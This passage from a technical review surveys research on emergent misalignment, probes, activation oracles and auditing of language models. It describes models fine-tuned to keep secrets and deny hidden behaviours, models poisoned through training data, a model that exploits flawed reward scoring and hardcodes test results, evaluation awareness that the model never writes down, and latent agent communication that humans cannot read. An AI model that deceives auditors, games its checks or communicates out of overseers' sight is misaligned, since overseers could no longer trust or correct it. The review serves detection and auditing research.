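A natural explanation is that the model already has some representation of a villain or a careless adviser, and that training on bad answers strengthens it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on GPT-4o itself, whose internals they could access because they work at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, and picked the 1,000 that increased most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the model along each to see which affected its behaviour.

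The most powerful feature normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them behave better. It also gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero.

Outsiders couldn't have found that feature, but they could have run some of the paper's other experiments through the API. In one, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, and when 75% of the code was insecure. They also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

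Outside researchers used open-weight models to study the mechanism, and Wang and colleagues describe two such studies. Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and also with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues compared activations from misaligned and aligned answers, and found one direction that induced misalignment when added and reduced it when removed. They also found that, within one misaligned model, different rank-1 adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment.

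Later work supports the persona explanation in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders on four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. The features may well come from ordinary writing, but whether fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment also seems to depend on the format of the training data.

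Nadaf went a step further and interfered with the representation during training. He first had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as careful. The differences in its hidden states gave him a small set of directions, which he obtained before any harmful fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length one, the code removes them from a hidden state with

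$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$

Removing these directions from the model's hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, and adding the real ones to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. No fine-tuning API lets a user change hidden states during training.

The result is less decisive than these numbers make it look. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked much of the learning and not just its harmful side effects. In a separate test on the same model, the original contrast between insecure and educational code didn't reappear. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational code. What happens in this 14-billion-parameter model may therefore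 differ somewhat from what happened in GPT-4o.

Costa and Vicente combined both kinds of evidence in a single study. They had each model fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest possible rating 73% of the time, compared with 48% after secure code and 19% originally. They suspected that bad training data had damaged the model's ability to represent distinct characters, but the answers alone couldn't confirm this. They therefore recorded Qwen3-235B's hidden states for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated how many directions these effectively varied along:

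$\text{PR} = \dfrac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. If ten directions have equal variation and the rest have none, the result is 10. The result was lower for the model fine-tuned on insecure code than for the one fine-tuned on secure code or the original model, most clearly in the final layers. This supports the paper's explanation, but the comparison used only one training run of each kind.

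### Checkpoints and the choice of training method

Schreiber and Goldstein used intermediate checkpoints to find out when misalignment appears. They trained 12 open-weight models with LoRA on secure and insecure code, twice each, and saved a copy every five steps. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both runs. Three others did in only one. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it. One DeepSeek run reached 93.3% at step 8 of 40, and its alignment deteriorated sharply afterwards.

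Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid this misalignment by stopping training early. That seems reasonable for insecure code, but they counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant misalignment, so a checkpoint with a small effect could pass. They also found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, but that result depends on the data. Turner and colleagues used other datasets and got 40% misaligned answers from models with 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice had a stronger effect than insecure code.

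The training method can also affect the result. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data didn't. The hidden states moved towards a misaligned-persona direction under LoRA (a cosine similarity of 0.17 at rank 1) and away from it under full fine-tuning (−0.10). With a second set of prompts, one of the two similarities changed sign, but LoRA still moved the model further towards misalignment than full fine-tuning did.

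If OpenAI uses full fine-tuning, as Costa and Vicente state, then GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 don't follow this pattern. API users can't investigate this because they can't choose the training method. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used automatic settings for GPT-4.1 and rank-32 LoRA with settings from earlier research for two open-weight models, so differences between the models could come partly from how they were trained.

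With downloaded weights, researchers can vary such settings on purpose. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three successive rounds, saving a checkpoint every five steps. It used a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter to check whether misalignment develops differently when the adapter can change the model in more ways. Since results differ so much between models, datasets and training methods, researchers should probably be cautious about any explanation based on one model and one dataset.

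### Training adapters on someone else's hardware

Experiments like these take little compute on smaller models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on 4,100 examples in 20 to 75 minutes per run, using one H100- or H200-class processor. A much larger model such as Qwen3.5-397B takes up about 794 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a research group would need ten H100s just to load it. A hosted service such as Tinker helps with models of this size by supplying the hardware.

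Tinker gives researchers much more control than OpenAI's API. It can compute gradients, update the adapter, generate text from the partly trained model (`sample`) and save the model's state (`save_state`). Because the training loop runs on the researcher's machine, the researcher decides what data to send next, which loss to use and when to stop. A researcher could test for misalignment every five steps, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, and go back to the last safe checkpoint.

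Once researchers have downloaded the finished adapter, they can analyse its matrices without running the large model, for example by comparing the directions in $B$ with a known persona direction. To see how the adapter changes hidden states, they have to combine it with the public weights and run the model themselves or on a service that exposes activations.

The limits are mostly inside the training step. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so a researcher can't use it to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. It also doesn't list any function for reading or changing hidden states, which rules out Nadaf's experiment. The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers change hidden states, access gradients and update weights, so it would suit that experiment better if it hosts the right model.

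None of this helps researchers studying a closed model they can't fine-tune. They can still put bad examples in the prompt and see whether the model's other answers get worse. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Afonin and colleagues tried this in 2025 and got misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time with medical and security examples, but none with insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research.

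## What can auxiliary networks trained on activations do?

Unlike adapters, which change what a model does, auxiliary networks mostly leave the model as it is and work with its activations. Some classify or describe hidden states, some generate changes to them, and some predict the next few tokens. Researchers have used these networks to uncover things that a model's answers don't reveal, including secrets the researchers had trained it to keep. For finding hidden behaviour, though, careful prompting has often worked as well as methods that use activations, or better.

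| Network | Input | Output | Training objective | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A hidden state | Probability of a label | Match known labels | Read |
| Sparse autoencoder | A hidden state | Strengths of many features, mostly zero | Rebuild the hidden state from few features | Read |
| Activation oracle | Hidden states and a question | An answer in words | Predict the correct answer | Read, plus weights for a copy to fine-tune |
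| Natural language autoencoder | A hidden state | A description in words | Rebuild the hidden state from the description | Read, plus weights for copies to fine-tune |
| HyperSteer | A description of a behaviour, and activations | A steering vector | Make text with that behaviour more likely | Read, write and gradients |
| Draft heads | The final hidden state | Guesses at several coming tokens | Predict those tokens | Read, while the model runs |

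### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the linear classifier from activation steering, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, but here researchers use its output $p$ instead of the direction $w$.

Each training example is a hidden state with a label $y$, such as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$

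For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,097 trainable parameters, and 10,000 saved hidden states take up about 80 megabytes, so a laptop can train it once someone has recorded them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), much larger networks with extra training on narrow classification tasks consistently failed to outperform linear probes. But a probe only detects what its labels describe, and people can't label examples of a behaviour they don't yet suspect.

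Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They turn a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and then try to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually far more features than numbers in the hidden state, and a penalty in the loss keeps most of them at zero for any given token:

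$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$

A larger $\lambda$ means fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in activation space. The columns have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns to match. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features.

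The result is a list of numbered features without names. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves". To label a feature, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The guess can be wrong, and the features may not include the concept a researcher needs.

### Asking questions about activations

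An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt names the layer the hidden states came from, followed by one placeholder token for each of them and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds a saved vector $v_i$ to the hidden state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

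$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \dfrac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$

This rescales the saved vector to the length of the hidden state it is added to. If $h_i = (3, 4)$ and $v_i = (0, 2)$, the result is $(3, 9)$. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h_i$ instead of adding to it, but the vectors at those positions grew enormously during training.

The oracle's training set had about one million examples, or 65 million tokens. Some were questions about a system prompt, paired with hidden states from the conversation that followed it. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets. In about 600,000 examples, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the hidden states came from. Any text can supply such examples, because the tokens to predict are already in it. Training took 10 hours on an H100 processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours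 on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

All these hidden states came from the original models. The tests used fine-tuned versions with something to hide, and the prompts given to them didn't contain the secret:

- In Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
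- In the secret side constraint test, Llama-3.3-70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle got 59% and the best earlier interpretability method 52%.
- In the user gender test, Gemma-2-9B acted on a belief about the user's gender and denied having one. The oracle again did better than earlier interpretability methods.

Those earlier methods used up to four steps tuned to each task, while the oracle answered a single question. Prompting was a stronger baseline. The best prompting method had the model continue the user's message from an opening like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests and did worse on the other. Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles could detect hallucinations, but so could simple prompts.

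A fourth test used models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, and an auditing agent used the oracle's answers to try to work out what the training had been about. This approach scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as an earlier method that needed tuning for each model and slightly better than prompting.

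Three of the paper's authors work at Anthropic and repeated part of the study on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model. They tested whether an oracle could recover facts about 100 invented people that the model had learned in fine-tuning. The model's input contained only a name, and the oracle had to give a fact such as that person's favourite food. The Haiku oracle got 35% right, compared with about 14% for the open-weight oracles and 5% for open-weight models without oracle training. Changing the training data hardly affected the Haiku oracle's score, whereas the open-weight oracles improved with more varied data. The method works on at least one closed model, but only Anthropic could test this. The secret-keeping tests used only open-weight models.

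### Can researchers trust the answers?

An oracle can answer correctly without learning anything from the activations beyond the nearby text. Most of its training examples involve predicting that text, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, using 54 short pieces of reasoning that could appear both in a complete problem and in one with information missing. The words were identical, so only the activations could show which problem the model was working on. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

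An oracle can also appear to succeed by drawing on its own knowledge instead of the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked a Qwen oracle what its target model was hiding about censored subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened its own censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, recommends always running an oracle without activations for comparison.

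Bauer and colleagues think that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. The Qwen oracles tend to say "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, an oracle had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so the logprobs for "Yes" and "No" contained a clear signal that the written answers didn't. Scoring doesn't explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, though from only 20 prompts. Better training data and hidden states from several layers nearly doubled the oracle's score on Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but they report that it still hallucinates frequently.

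A wrong answer does less harm if the oracle reports low confidence in it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on four oracles with secret words, using 6,000 samples for each. They asked each oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100, and separately measured how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement |
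|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

An oracle's stated confidence is useless for judging whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, although it was right in about a fifth of cases, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between samples works much better. Having the oracle choose from a list of 20 options works best, because an oracle that can write anything often writes a generic word like "secret" or "password". The probabilities it gives to the options also separate right from wrong answers very well, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.96.

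An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no list of possible answers, but some questions have only two. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to judge whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment" by comparing the oracle's scores for the two words. It presents the words in both orders to cancel out any preference for the one that comes last.

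An oracle trained on the model under suspicion can be worse at revealing what that model hides than one trained on the original model, before fine-tuning. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and trained an oracle on each. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. Linear probes could still find the word in these oracles' own activations, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. An auditor should therefore also try an oracle trained on the original model, if that model is available.

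### Descriptions that have to be good enough to rebuild the activation

Nobody knows the full contents of a hidden state, so training an oracle means finding questions whose answers are known from elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. The verbaliser writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$, and the reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the average error:

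$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser (AV) learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor recovers $h$ from the verbaliser's description. After training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in hidden states.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the description readable by first training both networks on text summaries, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. Descriptions still often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring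 tokens are more likely to be true.

### Writing interventions and guessing ahead

The reconstructor turns words into activations, so researchers can also use it for steering. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

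HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as part of another network. As Yang and colleagues describe it, HyperSteer takes a behaviour described in words, together with the model's activations, and generates a steering vector. If $c$ is the description, $x$ the prompt and $y$ an answer that shows the behaviour, training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$L = -\sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h + v_\phi(c, h)\right)$

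For each new concept, a trained hypernetwork requires only a description, whereas difference in means requires new examples. A related method, FLAS, computes a direction for each point in activation space and moves the activation along these directions in steps. In Yang and colleagues' tests, neither the hypernetwork nor FLAS expressed a concept more strongly than prompting did without causing larger side effects.

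Draft heads have a more practical purpose, which is to make generation faster. A language model normally runs once for every token. Draft heads are small networks that use its final hidden state $h_t$ to guess tokens further ahead. In the simplest design, the model predicts the next token $x_{t+1}$ as usual, and head $k$ predicts the one $k$ places after it:

$p_k = \text{softmax}(U_k h_t), \qquad L = -\sum_k \log p_k(x_{t+1+k})$

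The model then checks all the guesses in one run, which takes little longer than processing a single token because most of the time goes into reading the weights from memory. It keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from its own choice, and replaces that one with its own choice. If the first two of three guesses are right, the run yields three tokens instead of one. Wrong guesses waste time but don't change the answer, provided the software always picks the model's most probable token. If the software samples tokens instead, a similar check preserves the model's probabilities. API users can't attach draft heads to a closed model, but they lose only speed, and the provider can use draft heads for them.

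### Decodable information may not be information the model uses

Suppose a model decides whether to buy a car based only on the year it was built. If the prompt also mentions the colour, a probe can probably read the colour from the hidden state, because the model has processed the word, even though the colour doesn't affect the decision.

A probe is accurate if hidden states vary with the label along some direction, but later layers determine whether that direction affects the model's decision. Even a perfect probe may detect information that has no effect. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation, as in patching, or at least compute the gradient of the output with respect to it. Larger probes may also calculate the answer themselves. For example, if hidden states represent two numbers, a large enough probe could learn to add them even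 if the model never did.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) created 720 models to test such tools. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten attributes, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Gradient methods picked out the attributes that determined the decision. Several other tools mostly reflected the attributes in the prompt and their values. These included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's last weight matrix to an earlier hidden state to see which tokens it favours.

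Information that an auxiliary network extracts from activations can be a good lead for an auditor even if the model doesn't use it. It explains the model's behaviour only if the model uses it, which an intervention has to confirm.

### How much internal access adds to an audit

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests or inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

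| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of those three, without generated inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside a conversation, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These three methods worked well only when another model generated many varied inputs. None of the five tools that used activations came close to the three best results. On the easiest models to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

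Some auxiliary networks were very useful for particular behaviours. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs each with prefilling and text completion with generated inputs.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected results, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, so a newer one might make better use of the same tools.

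AuditBench doesn't show that an ordinary API is enough. Text completion and user sampling require control over the model's raw input text, but a chat API first puts the user's words into a conversation format. Prefilling is possible only if the provider allows it. An auditor restricted to normal chat would be like the agent with no extra tool, which scored 35.5%. Downloaded weights would help this auditor even if they never looked at the activations.

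In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues tested when access to a model's internals helps an agent predict the model's decisions. The agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. If the model had learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

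They also proved a limit on the gain. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new case, $Y$ the model's decision on it and $W$ the output of the internal tool. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$

Here $I$ is the information the tool adds about the decision beyond what the agent already has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain can't exceed ten percentage points. Better evidence from prompting leaves less for any tool to add.

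Results like these depend on how realistic the test models are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that fine-tuning had damaged some of Pando's models. In a sample of 80 Pando models, chat quality averaged 86% of the original model's. After a gentler form of training, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damaged models make some tools that read a model's internals look worse than they are.

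They also audited 163 models that were biased on medical questions, for example towards lower doses for Asian patients. All three internal tools they tried improved the audits for racial bias, but steering made the audits for age bias worse.

Token probabilities can be more useful than hidden states. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examines 108 models, each poisoned through the training data for one task, and tries to find that task among 141. Comparing the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models put the right task in the top three for 66 of the 108, compared with 25 for hidden states and 29 for attention outputs. The internal signals succeeded on every model only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

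The best case for internal access comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The auditing agent had to find both the model's odd habits and the reason behind them. With a natural language autoencoder and ordinary conversation, it did this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting flawed scoring. When the agent could search just the pretraining data, which included documents about these flaws, it did well without any internal tools. So reading activations was most valuable when the agent had no easier way to find the evidence. Outsiders auditing a closed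 model usually lack the training data too, so they would probably benefit most from internal access.

### What an API user can train instead

An API user can train a classifier on the text a closed model returns. One way is to convert each answer to a vector with an embedding model, which may be open-weight, and train a linear probe on the vectors. Another is to fine-tune a small open-weight model to judge the answers. Either method is enough to detect behaviour that shows in the text. In AuditBench, the agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion from chat alone.

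A probe can flag a problem while the model is still reading the prompt, whereas a text classifier has to wait for an answer. The classifier also misses changes that don't yet show in the text. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. An activation oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output did not.

Classifiers on text also miss what a model represents but never writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs in 16 evaluations that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In ten of them, descriptions of its hidden states referred to being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote about being tested. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the tests more realistic. An API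 user could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but the question might prompt it to work this out for the first time, and the answer might not be honest.

API users are at a greater disadvantage when a model's reasoning is hidden. In Wang, Bau and Wallace's medical audits, prompting worked best on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). The strongest closed models don't show their full reasoning, so a classifier can't use it as evidence.

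Fine-tuning might give API users another way to find hidden behaviours, where a provider still offers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a restricted set of parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers, which brings out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The paper hasn't yet compared the method with other auditing tools, and a fine-tuning API may not let users restrict training in the same way.

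## How do agents communicate through internal states instead of text?

Auxiliary networks turn activations into output people can use, such as a label or description. A second language model can also take activations directly as input. Researchers mostly try this in multi-agent systems, where several models, or copies of one model, work on the same task. Each agent has its own instructions, such as to plan a solution or criticise the plan.

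Agents normally exchange text. The sender generates a message one token at a time, and software puts it into the receiver's prompt. This works between any two models, open or closed, and people can read every message. In latent communication, the receiver gets embeddings, hidden states or a KV cache instead of text, which requires access to the internals of both models. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 such methods and names the release of open-weight models as one reason they became practical.

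### How much information fits into a token

The usual argument for latent communication is that text discards most of what the sender has computed. A token from a vocabulary of size $V$ conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits, or about 17 bits for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 128,256 tokens. Each of that model's hidden states holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is nearly 4,000 times as much.

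*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of information that agents can lose when they communicate in text. LLaMA2-70B wrote "9" in an answer where "6" was correct. The model had also given "6" some probability, but an agent that reads the message receives only the "9".

A text message of 100 tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits. A hidden state, meanwhile, may carry less information than its capacity allows. The sender computes it from its weights and the text it has processed, so it can't contain more information than these do. A text of 200 tokens contributes at most 3,400 bits, however many numbers the hidden state holds. A receiver with the same weights and text could compute the hidden state itself, so it would gain no information from being sent it. Sending the state is useful only if the receiver has different text or weights, or if it saves the receiver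 some computation.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that one hidden state of Qwen3-8B can be worth 377 tokens. They assume that a hidden state is a sum of $d$ independent directions, each with a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. This allows $3^d$ different states, so a text of $n$ tokens can distinguish all of them only if

$V^n \ge 3^d$, which means $n \ge d\,\dfrac{\log 3}{\log V}$

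With $d = 4{,}096$ and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, $n$ is 377. But this figure is based only on how many states the assumption allows. To use them all, the sender would have to set 4,096 coefficients independently, and the receiver would have to respond differently to every combination. The proof doesn't show that either happens.

### Averaged embeddings

Pham and colleagues' method, CIPHER, preserves some of the sender's uncertainty by never choosing a token. At each step, the sender computes its usual probabilities $p_i$ and uses them to average the embeddings $e_i$ of the whole vocabulary:

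$\bar e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\, e_i$

Suppose the embedding of "9" is $(4, 0)$, the embedding of "6" is $(0, 2)$, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The weighted average is $(2.4, 0.8)$. The sender appends this vector to its own input, where the chosen token's embedding would normally go, and computes the next vector. It stops when the nearest token to a new vector is the end-of-text token, or when the message reaches its maximum length.

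Pham and colleagues used CIPHER for debates. Each agent answers a question, receives all the agents' answers as vectors placed after the question's embeddings, and answers again. After the last round, software replaces each vector with the nearest token so that people can read the answers. At a temperature close to zero, nearly all the weight is on one token, so the message is almost ordinary text. Higher temperatures give more weight to tokens the sender considered less likely.

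CIPHER also works between models with the same vocabulary but different embeddings, such as LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B. In that case, the software weights the receiver's embeddings by the sender's probabilities. If the vocabularies differ, some of the sender's tokens have no counterpart in the receiver's embedding table. CIPHER doesn't shorten the message, because the sender still generates one vector for every token it would have written.

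### Hidden states

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) describes activation communication (AC), which passes a single hidden state from the middle of one model to the middle of another. In one test, the sender's prompt is "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens." and the receiver's is "Which country is Alice located in?"

The sender runs only as far as layer 26 and produces no text. The software saves the hidden state $a$ of its last token. The receiver also runs as far as layer 26, and there the software changes the hidden state $b$ of the receiver's last token in one of three ways:

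$b' = a, \qquad b' = a + b, \qquad b' = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b)$

The receiver runs its remaining layers from $b'$ and writes its answer as usual. Setting $b' = a$ is activation patching between two agents. The receiver loses one of its own hidden states, but it can still attend to its earlier tokens, which contain most of the question. Setting $b' = a + b$ keeps both vectors but roughly doubles the vector's length, making it longer than the later layers would normally encounter.

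Two models may have hidden states of different sizes. Llama-3.2-3B uses 3,072 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096, so by default AC changes only the last 3,072 numbers in the larger model. This relies on the two models representing things in a similar way. Ramesh and Li also tried training a matrix $W$ to translate between them. If $y_i$ and $z_i$ are the two models' hidden states for the same sentence, training minimises the average of

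$\lVert z_i - W y_i \rVert^2$

Training used 3,072 sentences from the web and was done once for the pair of models. It needs only saved hidden states, with no gradients through either model.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) describes Interlat, which passes a whole sequence of hidden states from one agent to another. Interlat collects the sender's last-layer hidden states as the sender generates a message. Because these states differ from embeddings, a small trained network converts them. Interlat then places the converted states between two special tokens in the receiver's input, where the embeddings of a text message would go. The converted states resemble a soft prompt that is different for every message.

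### KV caches

Zou and colleagues' method, LatentMAS, passes on everything the sender has stored for attention. In one version, four copies of a model work in a chain as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner processes the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. The planner then generates hidden states instead of tokens. It takes the last-layer hidden state at the latest position, uses it as the next input, and repeats this up to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call these hidden states latent thoughts.
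3. The software copies the keys and values of every layer, for both the prompt and the latent thoughts.
4. The critic loads this cache in front of its own, so it can attend to the planner's positions as if they were earlier text. It adds its own latent thoughts and passes on the longer cache.
5. The refiner does the same, and the solver writes the final answer as text.

The second step has the same difficulty as Interlat, because the model expects embeddings as input. LatentMAS handles this without training, by multiplying each hidden state by a matrix that it computes once from the weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new input is

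$e = h W_a$, where $W_a$ is the matrix $M$ that minimises $\lVert W_{\text{out}} M - W_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$

$W_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding table, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that turns final hidden states into scores. Both have one row per token. $W_a$ moves each token's row in $W_{\text{out}}$ as close as possible to its row in $W_{\text{in}}$, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

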